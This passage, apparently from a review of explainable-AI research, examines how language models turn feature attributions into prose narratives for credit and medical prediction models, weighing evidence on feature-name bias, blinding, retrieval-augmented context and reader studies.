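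Sheem and colleagues examined 18 explicit claims that some kind of meaning, such as feature names, improves prediction, and found that only one had a comparison that isolated the benefit. A developer who tested aliases by swapping them around would not isolate the benefit either, since worse narratives would show only that wrong aliases do harm.

### What names suggest and what models do

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested whether language models can tell how their own predictions depend on each feature. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance workers' licences. The researchers computed SHAP values for these predictions. In a separate prompt, they named one feature at a time and asked the model whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. An answer counted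 as right if it matched the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values.

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The four models' average agreement ranged from 25% to 50%, or from 29% to 57% when they also had to give a reason. Over all 188 pairs of model and feature, asking for a reason raised agreement only from 37% to 41%. Two of the models were wrong about even the most important bankruptcy feature, calling its impact positive when higher values clearly lowered their own predictions.

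AlMarri and colleagues infer that the stated directions come from "lexical priors", meaning associations with words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities". This is almost certainly right, because the question contained only the task and the feature's name. But they never changed a name, so they did not measure how much any particular word matters.

The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. A "positive" impact could mean one that makes bankruptcy more likely or one that is good for the company, and for profit these two readings give opposite answers. Agreement was highest for loan repayment, where the predicted outcome is the good one. With reasons, it was 52%, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. Three tasks are too few to be sure of this, but a narrative prompt can easily contain the same ambiguity.

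The comparison with LightGBM is more relevant to narratives, because narratives usually explain conventional prediction models like LightGBM that are trained on the data. On average, the SHAP values of the language models and of LightGBM had the same direction for only 55% to 60% of features, depending on the task. A language model that relied on its own assumptions about what a feature does would therefore often misreport how such a model uses that feature. The language models tested were small, and larger ones might match LightGBM more often.

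AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, found that on American loan records, LightGBM associated higher interest rates with a *higher* chance of repayment, while all three language models tested did the opposite. The language models' direction is the intuitive one, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM's direction is also possible because it had the lender's grade for each loan, which contains much of the same information about risk, so the remaining effect of the rate could go in either direction. A language model that had to explain LightGBM's score for a high interest rate would face the same conflict as with the reversed tables, but with a genuine attribution.

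### Rewording a ranking or guessing it

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans, with and without attributions. The researchers trained two models to predict default: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In one task, the prompt listed the names of all 24 features in order of importance, and the language model had to return them in the same order. In the other, the language model received the borrower's data and the predicted chance of default, and had to name the four most important features.

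The language models made only one error in 3,000 outputs when copying the list, changing "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years". They did badly without the list. The next table gives the average share of the four features that each language model named correctly, from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Prompt | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's data only | 0.06–0.20 | 0.10–0.23 |
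| With two solved examples | 0.18–0.52 | 0.20–0.38 |

Picking four of 24 features at random would give 0.17, and three of the six results without examples were below that. Feature names, values and extensive knowledge of credit therefore gave hardly any improvement over random selection. The features that generally matter in lending were evidently not the ones that mattered most in these models' predictions.

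Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should put computed attributions into words but not replace them. The guessing task is good evidence that the models can't replace attributions, but the copying task is much weaker evidence that they can describe them accurately. In the copying task, the list had no signs or scores, the output contained no prose, and the prompt forbade reordering features "based on feature meaning or credit-risk knowledge". The task does show that familiar feature names alone don't necessarily change a ranking when the instructions are this strict. The researchers did not test deliberately shuffled rankings, but suggest doing so in future to see whether a language model follows a ranking or overrides it.

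Explaining reasons in prose is harder for a language model than copying them as a list. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave phi-2, a small language model (2.7 billion parameters), the four main reasons for a credit prediction, with their real names and signs. In the case they examined, the narrative reversed the signs of three of the four, presenting features that had lowered the risk as raising it. The prompt also contained the applicant's full profile, an overall risk level and two further lists of important features, which phi-2 could also have drawn on.

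Pratama and Tseng blame the failure partly on unstable attributions, noting that the sign for income is split almost evenly across applicants. This explanation is unconvincing because a split is expected when high incomes lower the risk and low ones raise it, and the prompt gave phi-2 the sign for this applicant. The language model's small size is a likelier cause, though a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of the names. Whatever the cause, their advice to check each text after generation instead of relying on a careful prompt is sound.

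### Epistemic blinding

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, describes a way to measure how much prior knowledge affects an analysis. The method grew out of a system for finding genes that cancer drugs could target. A language model that ranks genes from a table also remembers which ones are famous, and its answer does not show how much came from each source. The protocol has six steps:

1. Find the columns with names that the language model may recognize, such as genes or companies.
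2. Replace each name with a random code, such as `Gene_088`, and use the same code in every table.
3. Look for other values that could reveal the identity, and rescale, group or remove them.
4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt, keeping the column headers, units and descriptions.
5. Run this prompt and a version with the real names in separate sessions, and compare the answers.
6. Change the codes back into names.

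Cuccarese had Claude choose and rank the best 20 of 100 genes for each of four cancers. Hiding the gene names changed 16% of the choices but not the number of already approved drug targets in the lists. For colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its own name but fifth as `Gene_088`. When the name was visible, Claude's justification mentioned "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which is true but which nothing in the table indicated.

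Names affected Claude's choices more when the data were less decisive. For acute myeloid leukaemia, where the data separated the candidates clearly, 90% of the choices were the same with and without names. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer with weaker signals, 75% were the same, and the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th place to third when Claude could see its name. In a similar test on about 500 large American companies, an average of seven of the 20 recommended shares changed.

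These percentages probably overstate the effect of names, because a language model's choices can also change between runs of the same prompt. Cuccarese ran each cancer only once per condition and does not report how much two blinded runs differ. The share test used five random seeds, and some companies moved the same way in four of them, which is better evidence of a real bias. The KRAS justification is the most convincing result, because the model could not have got it from the table.

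Removing a name does not always hide what it refers to. A mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, and market value and sector together identify most of the largest companies. Cuccarese therefore rescaled the financial figures within each sector before showing them to the language model.

Epistemic blinding hides the names of the rows and keeps the column headers, because an analyst has to know what a mutation frequency is before weighing it. Narratives mostly need the headers hidden instead, because the language model has rarely heard of a particular loan applicant, but headers such as "past failures" and "interest rate" suggest a direction of effect. A narrative prompt can omit the headers because the weighing is already done and the scores contain the result. Values can still reveal what a feature is, and this problem may be worse than in epistemic blinding,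 since a feature renamed "F5" is easy to recognize if its value is "rents".

### A two-stage design for narratives

Cuccarese advises against blinding when a task is meant to use the language model's knowledge. A narrative needs that knowledge for clear wording, which depends on knowing what the features are, but its directions should come only from the table. One could therefore write the narrative in two stages. In the first, a language model would state the direction and rank of each feature under a neutral name. The second stage would restore the real names and values.

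None of the studies here tested narratives written by hiding feature names from the language model and restoring them afterwards. AlMarri and colleagues suggested using neutral names such as *f*₁ in prompts and changing them back for human readers, but they did not try it. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, built a system that masks names, has a language model answer and then restores them, but they tested it on exam questions and similar tasks.

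The loan to the 22-year-old makes a suitable example, because GPT-4.1 got several of its directions wrong. Here, positive scores favour bad risk. The first stage would contain only the first two columns of this table:

| Code | SHAP value | Restored in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | +0.13 | loan amount, 3,632 euros |
| F1 | −0.12 | age, 22 |
| F5 | −0.04 | housing, rents |
| F2 | −0.03 | duration, 24 months |
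| F3 | −0.03 | sex, female |

The draft might read:

> F4 raised the score the most, by 0.13. F1 lowered it almost as much, by 0.12. F5, F2 and F3 each lowered it slightly.

After the second stage, it would become:

> The loan amount of 3,632 euros raised the predicted risk the most, by 0.13. The applicant's age of 22 lowered it almost as much, by 0.12. Renting, the 24-month term and the applicant's sex each lowered it slightly.

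Nothing in the first stage suggests that being young or renting should count against an applicant, provided the prompt leaves out feature values and descriptions as well as names. The prompt should also omit the predicted probability, which is another possible cause of the changed signs in the tests with reversed tables.

Software that replaces feature names with codes should assign the codes at random for each case. A language model might treat F1 as the most important feature, and Sheem and colleagues found that even the assignment of neutral identifiers affects results. Each feature also needs its own code. When Deußer and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini stories that required several steps of reasoning, it scored 0.70 with a unique placeholder for each name, 0.58 with category labels such as "city", and 0.52 with the same marker for every name. Telling it that the text was anonymized made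 no clear difference.

The scores themselves must stay visible. In one example, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, and the language model correctly concluded that the euro had gained value. When both amounts were masked, the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

### What the two-stage design would cost

The risk from prior knowledge returns in the second stage, when the names are inserted. Search and replace cannot change whether a feature raised or lowered the score, but it easily produces clumsy sentences such as "housing: rents lowered the score". Writing each alias beforehand as a phrase that fits a sentence, such as "renting", would help. A language model could make the text smoother still, but it would have the real names and might wrongly reverse a surprising effect, such as an applicant's youth lowering the risk. The final text would therefore need a check against the table,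 even if the coded draft had passed one.

A more basic objection is that the first stage hardly needs a language model. The direction is the sign of the score, and the rank comes from sorting the scores by size, so a short program could write the draft above without errors. A language model would be worth using only if the draft required judgement, such as deciding which small scores to group together, but many such judgements depend on what the features mean. In the loan data used by Geng and colleagues, "Highest FICO Score" and "Lowest FICO Score" are the two ends of one narrow range for a borrower's credit score. A person would probably discuss them together, but a language model given only the labels F7 and F12 would have no basis for grouping them.

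Blinding also hides odd scores. A large attribution for a record number is a warning sign, but it can't be recognized as one when the feature is labelled F9. The second stage would have to check for such cases, with an instruction to report them without changing the direction. The design also wouldn't protect against a false alias or a reversed housing code, because the second stage would insert the error into an otherwise faithful sentence. Any reasons added at that stage would still come from prior knowledge, since the coded draft can't contain any.

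Restoring the names can also fail. When Deußer and colleagues masked "Europe" in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, the language model answered with a made-up placeholder that matched no real name. Software can catch this by rejecting any placeholder that isn't in the table, but the model then has to try again.

The reversed tables would be a good test of the design. Researchers could generate narratives with real names, with several random sets of codes, and with the names swapped among the features, then score each narrative against the table in its prompt. Comparing the scores for real names and codes would show how much the names contribute to the errors. The swapped names would show only how much harm false names do.

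Researchers should then compare the finished narratives with those from He and Martens's feedback loop, which removed most errors while keeping the real names. Unless the two-stage design does better, hiding the names is probably more useful for finding the cause of errors than for writing explanations for readers.

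## Case studies that add documents, ontologies and interaction data

Hiding feature names keeps a language model's prior knowledge out of its narrative. Most developers of medical systems have instead given the model extra knowledge from sources that a reader can check. If a narrative explains a score with a sentence from a clinical guideline, a doctor can at least look the sentence up.

### How retrieval works

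Guidelines can run to hundreds of pages, but only a few paragraphs matter for any one patient. *Retrieval* automatically selects those paragraphs for the prompt. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, a system that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report for the doctor.

1. Software splits the American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines into 382 passages of at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.
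2. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software converts the query in the same way and finds the passages with the closest lists.
4. A second model compares each of these candidates directly with the query and ranks them again.
5. The software combines the two rankings and puts the best passages into the prompt, with their section and page numbers.

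In a system that explains attributions, the query would usually come from the features with the largest scores, and the prompt would include the passages alongside the attribution table.

To combine the rankings, the software gives each passage the score

1/(*k* + first rank) + 1/(*k* + second rank)

where *k* is a constant, usually 60. A passage ranked second and third scores 0.0320 and narrowly beats one ranked first and fifth, which scores 0.0318.

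On 49 test questions, the top five passages included an average of 74.5% of the relevant ones. Closeness alone gave 70.4%, and the second model's ranking alone gave 69.7%, because that model tended to favour long discussions when the answer was in a short recommendation or a table. Even the best method missed about a quarter of the relevant passages, and irrelevant ones may take their place. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that irrelevant passages can significantly harm what a language model writes.

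A language model can also attach a sound recommendation to the wrong source, an error Shueh and colleagues call "citation drift". They planted 12 errors in reports, including altered values and wrong citations, and simple programs caught all of them. A language model that checked whether the passages supported each recommendation caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims. It labeled three of the four it missed "uncertain", which the system treats as a pass.

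### When a true passage is wrong for the case

Checks like these compare the text with the passages, so they can't detect a passage that is true but doesn't apply. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a system that predicts diabetes and retrieves passages from StatPearls, a medical reference work. One patient had a glucose level of 187. The language model, Mixtral, noted that the retrieved documents contained no specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes. It then gave a normal range of 70 to 99 mg/dL and a prediabetes range of 110 to 125, and concluded that the patient had diabetes because 187 was higher than both.

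Those ranges apply to people who have been fasting. The dataset, a standard collection of records from Pima women in Arizona, contains glucose levels measured two hours into a test in which people drink a sugar solution. The usual threshold for diabetes in that test is 200, so 187 counts as prediabetes. The patient did have diabetes according to the records, so Mixtral's answer was right but its reasoning was not. A feature description with the words "two hours after a glucose drink" would probably have prevented the mistake. (One of the documents that Mixtral listed as relevant was an entry titled "Mean", presumably about the statistical average.)

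The explanation also wasn't of the system's main prediction. That prediction comes from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but Mixtral made its own prediction and explained that instead. The system shows the explanation only when the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of patients. Two unrelated classifiers that predicted diabetes equally often would match about 54% of the time. Even a match that isn't due to chance doesn't mean that both predictions rely on the same features. Mixtral relied on glucose alone, while the LIME scores for the random forest also gave some weight to body mass index and age. Mannocci and colleagues tested only the predictions, not the quality of the explanations.

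The reports by Shueh and colleagues have a similar gap because their "key risk factors" come from six fixed rules about blood sugar, weight, blood pressure and blood fats, not from attributions. A blood sugar level in the prediabetes range therefore appears as a key factor whether or not it affected the predicted risk.

Supplying attributions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model has learned that patients with diagnosed high blood pressure develop kidney disease less often, because doctors treat and monitor them. A guideline passage stating that high blood pressure damages the kidneys is true, but placing it beside a negative attribution score can make the language model more likely to reverse the sign and say that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk. The false narrative would then cite a real source, which would make it harder to doubt.

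### NEURON's five sources

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) combines more kinds of context than any other system here. Its models predict whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and cover 13,659 stays, about 15% of which ended in death. The 18 clinical features are age, laboratory results, vital signs, urine output and the use of four drugs.

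The system also uses SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. It is an *ontology*, which means it records relations between concepts, such as that acute heart failure is a kind of heart failure. Software converts the concepts recorded for each admission into 32 numbers and a set of category counts, which the prediction models use as extra features. These features raised the best model's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77.

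The narrative is a separate stage:

1. SHAP gives each feature a score. The 32 numbers have no readable meaning, so the software merges them into a single item.
2. A program ranks the features, takes each direction from the sign of the score, and compares each value with a clinical threshold.
3. The system retrieves SNOMED CT concepts and clinical notes, filtered so that they belong to the right stay.
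4. It adds a hand-made knowledge base with a typical threshold, an expected direction and a short interpretation for each of the 18 features.
5. The language model Qwen2.5 14B writes a section on each source, followed by an "integrated interpretation".

Leaving the directions to a program sensibly protects against "corrected" signs. The integrated interpretation is riskier because it mixes information the prediction model used with information it never received. The printed example mentions acute respiratory failure, which is not one of the 18 features. It may come from the SNOMED CT concepts, which the prediction model received in condensed form, or from the notes, which it did not receive. Because the prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution, a reader can't tell which source it came from.

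The notes could also contain information from after the time of the prediction. MIMIC-IV's linked notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, and a discharge summary describes the whole stay, including how it ended. A narrative that drew on one could use events from the last day of the stay to explain a prediction based only on first-day data.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues took the thresholds in the knowledge base from published research, but some of it concerns other patients. The age threshold comes from a study of pneumonia, and the one for blood clotting comes from a study of bleeding in elderly Japanese patients taking warfarin. The threshold for urine output is in millilitres per kilogram per hour, although body weight is not among the features. Comparing the thresholds with the study's own patient data shows a further problem:

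| Feature | Threshold for concern | Average among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 or over | 69.1 |
| Lowest oxygen saturation | 91% or below | 90.5% |
| Lowest diastolic blood pressure | below 50–55 mmHg | 45.4 mmHg |

The average survivor is past all three thresholds. For oxygen and blood pressure, this is probably because the features record the lowest reading of the first day, whereas such thresholds usually apply to a single ordinary reading. A patient with a lowest diastolic pressure of 48 was doing better than the average survivor, so the SHAP value may well be negative, but the knowledge base would still label the reading "critical hypotension".

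### What NEURON's scores measure

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the narratives with the SHAP values written out as text, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Another language model, gpt-oss 20B, did all the scoring, although the researchers call these criteria "human-aligned". They plan to survey clinicians later.

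Sensemaking accounts for just over half of the total gain, and faithfulness for less than 1%. The definition of sensemaking includes "constructing an interpretive narrative", so a list of scores was bound to do badly on it. The comparison is good evidence that the judge could recognize a narrative, but not that the narrative's medical content was right.

The averages come from 30 runs that all gave the language model the same patient stay, SHAP values and retrieved evidence. The runs therefore show only how much the scores vary when the model rewrites one patient's explanation. The system may perform differently on patients with less typical results or contradictory notes.

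The narratives also covered 0.942 of the "SHAP mass", which is

coverage = total size of the scores of the features mentioned / total size of the scores of all the important features

If three features had scores of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.02, a narrative that mentioned the first two would cover 80% of the total absolute score. A feature counts if the narrative names it, even if the direction is wrong. Since a program had already put the list of important features in the prompt, high coverage shows mainly that the language model didn't drop them. A stricter measure, which requires the right name, value and direction, gave 0.718. Some of that shortfall may come from the check itself, because the researchers compared each narrative with a slightly different, recalculated set of SHAP values.

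Most importantly, no condition tested a narrative without retrieval. Between the two columns of the table, the format changed from a list to prose, and the ontology, notes, knowledge base and treatment advice were all added together. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, and the change to prose alone could explain much of the gain, so the gain can't be attributed to the added knowledge.

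### The same narrative with and without documents

Miyaji and Corrêa (2025), in *Enhancing ML Explainability with Multi-Agent LLMs*, did include the missing condition. They explained 100 predictions of whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year, using SHAP and LIME scores and the same basic prompt throughout. The language model received either no documents, summaries of retrieved documents, or those summaries plus the results of a web search. Scores run from 1 to 5:

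| Added to the prompt | Soundness | Context-awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.96 | 4.64 |
| Retrieved documents | 4.94 | 4.86 |
| Retrieved documents and web search | 4.97 | 4.96 |

Retrieval raised context-awareness but barely changed soundness, the absence of errors. As in *LLMs for XAI*, however, a narrative must add a reason to get the top mark for context-awareness. The experiment therefore shows that a language model adds many reasons without documents and more with them, but not that documents make the reasons better. The same model, o3-mini, wrote and scored the narratives, and a single human expert checked a subset.

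The document collection included earlier research on the same income dataset, which is risky because a passage about which features mattered in another model may be wrong for this one. Current facts about wages from a web search could also mislead, because the data come from the 1994 census, when $50,000 had the buying power of more than $100,000 today. Miyaji and Corrêa also suggest that future work replace the numerical codes for categories with readable labels, which the system apparently lacked.

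### Guidelines for patients with diabetes

In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) used a model to estimate the risk that a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease within a year. SHAP identified the diagnoses that mattered most to the prediction, and software turned each into a question such as "What can be done for Essential Hypertension?" Older language models then searched the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for answers. Because these models select sentences instead of writing new ones, they can't misquote a guideline, but they can pick the wrong part of it.

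For 71 questions about diseases, the best model's first answer was relevant about 47% of the time. For drugs, the best models exceeded 90%, but there were only six questions. The researchers suggest that drugs were easier because the guidelines mention them by name. They used medical vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, to filter out answers about the wrong kind of thing. With the language model BERT, the filtering raised average precision from 0.39 to 0.44 but lowered the share of relevant answers found from 0.24 to 0.19. In 18 tests of whether advice matched a patient's laboratory value, the system wrongly accepted the advice three times. An author prepared the reference answers for the disease questions, and a clinician on the team checked some of them.

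Four clinicians then each reviewed three patients on a dashboard that showed the predictions, SHAP scores and guideline answers. All four valued the connection to the guidelines. One asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease, the kind of doubt an odd attribution should prompt. Others wanted to see the patient's kidney function, but the prediction model used only diagnoses, age group and sex.

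Another clinician was pleased to learn of a link between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. But the association's advice on coeliac disease mainly concerns type 1 diabetes, and every patient in the study had type 2. The link may therefore be true but have little relevance to the patient and none to the prediction.

A more general problem is that the questions cover how to manage a condition, not why it raised the risk. The answers may help with treatment, but they explain the attribution only incidentally. The interviews are reasonable evidence that doctors want this information, but they can't show whether it improved anyone's understanding of the prediction, because nobody used the dashboard without the guideline answers.

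### Interactions between features

Context can also come from the prediction model itself. A SHAP value includes a feature's share of any *interaction*, the part of an effect that appears only when two features occur together. In the earlier example of a garden and a location in town, the interaction is the price predicted with both, minus the prices with each alone, plus the price with neither:

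230,000 − 210,000 − 200,000 + 200,000 = $20,000

SHAP splits the $20,000 interaction equally between the garden and the location. The garden gets its own $10,000 plus half the interaction, and the location, which adds nothing on its own, gets the other half. The usual table shows only the totals, $20,000 and $10,000, so a language model can't infer from it that the location matters only for a house with a garden.

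In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 interaction values for a model that predicts how many errors a signal will pick up crossing an optical network. DeepSeek-R1 explained 40 predictions twice, once from a plain prompt with SHAP values and once from a structured prompt that added the interactions. Two senior researchers in the field rated the explanations in random order, without being told which prompt had produced each one.

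| Measure | Plain prompt | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0–5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two raters judged 40 explanations, so each percentage is based on 80 judgements. Correctness differed by only one judgement, 78 against 77, and coverage by five. The difference in usefulness was larger, though individual ratings varied widely. In an earlier study of the same task by an overlapping team, ChatGPT 3.5 reached only 65% correctness, so the choice of language model probably mattered far more than the interactions.

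The structured prompt also defined what a positive score means, asked for the two or three most important features, and requested practical advice. Any of these could make an explanation more useful to an engineer. The study did not test the structured prompt without the interaction values, though doing so would have taken little extra effort.

The ratings can miss unsupported claims, as one pair of explanations shows. The signal passed through six spans of fibre, and the span count had a SHAP value of −0.0033. Given the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that *more* spans reduce errors, but given the structured prompt, it wrote that *fewer* do. The score alone supports neither claim, because it shows only that having six spans lowered this prediction relative to the baseline. The second claim is probably right, since another case with 13 spans had a positive score and longer routes generally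 add noise. A reference value for the number of spans would have helped more here than interaction data.

The structured prompt has one good instruction for unexpected scores. If a feature seems to reduce errors when it was not expected to, the language model must check the interaction values before drawing a conclusion, so it considers a measured explanation before inventing one. The request for advice worked less well. DeepSeek-R1 recommended lowering the modulation order from 64 towards 16, which would reduce errors but also cut the data carried by each symbol from six bits to four. The text doesn't mention this loss of capacity.

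### Domain knowledge through training

In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that explains predictions of battery health. They trained the language model on domain knowledge instead of putting it in the prompt. They first trained Llama 2 13B on nine documents about batteries and nine about SHAP, then on a summary of the prediction model's general patterns, and finally on sample questions with correct answers. With this approach, readers can't trace a claim to its source, as they could with retrieval.

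In a survey of 61 people, the trained chatbot's explanation scored higher for clarity, interpretability and ease than a SHAP chart or an untrained chatbot's explanation. Everyone saw the three in the same order, with the trained chatbot's explanation last, so practice with the example may have raised its scores.

The training results also suggest that the battery documents contributed little to the answers. On a test with questions like those users would ask, the model's error measure fell from 2.56 to 2.31 after training on the documents, did not change after training on the summary, and fell to 1.12 after training on the sample answers. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the sample answers. Respondents may have preferred the trained chatbot for its style rather than its knowledge. Comparing it with a version trained only on the sample answers would have shown whether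 this was so. Bokstaller and colleagues report that the chatbot still sometimes hallucinated and struggled with technical terms.

### What case studies can establish

A single case study can prove that a design is feasible or that an error can happen. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran NEURON's language models locally, which matters to hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. When they tried a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, some narratives stated that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, even though both features were 0 and the prompt explained that 0 meant no drug. Developers therefore have reason to check statements about yes-or-no features with a program. Even the larger model added information that was in none of its five sources, so supplying more knowledge doesn't stop a language model from using its own.

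Case studies are much weaker evidence of how often such errors occur, because researchers choose which cases to report and usually adjust the prompt until the output looks good. Case studies also can't isolate the effect of context when the prompt, format and language model change along with it.

NEURON could provide a proper test of retrieval with few changes. Researchers would generate four narratives for each of several hundred patients, keeping the attributions, instructions and language model fixed: one with no added knowledge, one with the retrieved passages, one with equally long passages on an unrelated medical subject, and one with passages retrieved for a different patient. The difference in scores between the first two would be the effect of retrieval. The third would show whether medical-sounding text is enough to raise a judge's scores. If the fourth scored as well as the second,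 the judge would not be checking whether the added knowledge fits the patient.

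## What readers gain: ratings and decision tests

Scores for a narrative's accuracy or style don't measure whether it helps readers understand the prediction or make better decisions. Some researchers ask readers to rate an explanation, while others give them a task with a right answer and check whether the explanation helps. Readers usually rate narratives highly, but in the tasks narratives have had much smaller benefits and have sometimes done harm.

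### A chart with and without contextual text

The nearest thing to a reader test of context is the evaluation of ContextualSHAP by Dwiyanti and colleagues. Five laypeople and two doctors saw three explanations of the liver disease model: SHAP charts alone, the charts with ChatGPT's answer to a one-line request, and the charts with the package's contextual text. They rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5, with these averages:

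| Readers | Chart alone | Chart with generic text | Chart with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The laypeople preferred the contextual text to the generic text on every statement, but by different amounts:

| Statement (shortened) | Generic text | Contextual text |
|---|---|---|
| It felt relevant to my knowledge and background | 1.6 | 2.6 |
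| I feel confident that I understood the model's reasoning | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| It was clear and easy to comprehend | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Text and visuals together improved my understanding | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| It helped me understand how the model reached its decision | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Relevance improved most, perhaps because readable names and descriptions connect the chart to things people know, but its rating of 2.6 is still below the middle of the scale. Readers' confidence that they had understood rose twice as much as their rating of how much the explanation helped them understand the decision. With five people, a rise of 0.4 in an average rating is two points in total, so two people moving up one step each would produce it.

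The doctors' results are based on even less data. Their rise from 3.9 to 4.2 is a net gain of three points over ten answers. The averages for the chart alone leave out the statement about text and visuals because it didn't apply. Without that statement, the doctors' averages for the two texts are 4.0 and 4.25, a difference of one point in total per doctor across the four remaining statements.

The main problem is that the contextual prompt also added the table of SHAP values and the guard prompt, both of which could make a text clearer without any information about livers. A larger sample would not have solved this. The laypeople were Japanese, Indonesian and Chinese, and some valued getting explanations in their native language. If only the contextual text was in that language, translation alone could account for much of its advantage. The results suggest that the combined changes helped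 these laypeople, but they don't show whether the aliases, descriptions or background contributed.

The doctors said that extra text did no harm but that they preferred concise, focused explanations. The contextual text for the liver patient covered all nine features in the chart, including four with scores of only ±0.01 or ±0.02, and explained that AST is a liver enzyme. A doctor would probably have been happy with two sentences about AST, GGT and bilirubin.

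### What people report about narratives

Larger studies have compared narratives with charts without varying the context. In a pilot by Zytek and colleagues, 20 people recruited online rated narratives and bar charts that explained the same predictions of house prices and student results. Ratings again ran from 1 to 5:

| Agreement that the explanation... | Narrative | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| lets me understand the algorithm | 4.44 | 4.07 |
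| is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| shows me when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| is clear and easy to understand | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| has enough detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

Overall, twelve people preferred the narratives and four preferred the charts. The comparison somewhat favoured the narratives because the researchers had picked the ones they rated best in their earlier prompt experiment. They had given higher ratings to narratives that added reasons and comparisons with the average, which may be why readers found the narratives so much more detailed than charts of the same three features.

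Most people in the first row agreed that they understood the algorithm, although three attributions for one house reveal very little about how it works. Such ratings can therefore be better evidence of how an explanation made people feel than of what they learned.

Martens and colleagues found similar enthusiasm in a survey of 66 laypeople, who judged GPT-4's stories about SHAP values convincing in 93.2% of cases. Respondents saw a case's features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed if a story reversed a value's sign. In the team's survey about misclassified images, people took an average of 68 seconds to write their own explanation but five seconds to judge GPT-4's. The researchers count this as a gain in speed, but five seconds gives people time to notice that a story reads well and hardly any time to question it.

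*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is the most careful study of ratings. In it, 128 people rated seven explanation charts, each with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and half the participants saw the texts first. On a five-point scale, the texts raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and GPT-4o produced slightly larger gains, so a much newer language model did not obviously make the texts more helpful.

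The prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol about the prediction task, the field, the data labels and the model's performance. The charts kept the original feature labels, some of them obscure, so part of the gain may have come from text that explained those labels. While developing the prompt, Truss and colleagues also tried versions without this context and thought the contextual version came closest to explanations written by experts. This is mild support for supplying context, because the judgement was informal and the team's own, and participants saw only the contextual version.

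Some context can raise trust without explaining the prediction. The text about a rejected circuit board mentioned that heatmaps like the one shown had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The prompt included an instruction to give such figures. The improvement is a decent reason to trust the inspection system, but it doesn't explain why the system rejected this board. Even so, reported understanding rose more for this chart than for any other.

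People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The circuit-board text is around 200 words long, so they must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart. Nearly all of the rise in trust went together with a rise in reported understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that this would happen if the texts improved people's understanding, but also if a logical-sounding text only made them think they understood. The study didn't test understanding with questions that had right answers, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

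### A test of comprehension

Martens and colleagues had 68 laypeople imagine working at a bank and answer four questions about a credit model's decisions. Each person answered every question twice, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart, each time for a different loan applicant.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
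| Say how changes in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
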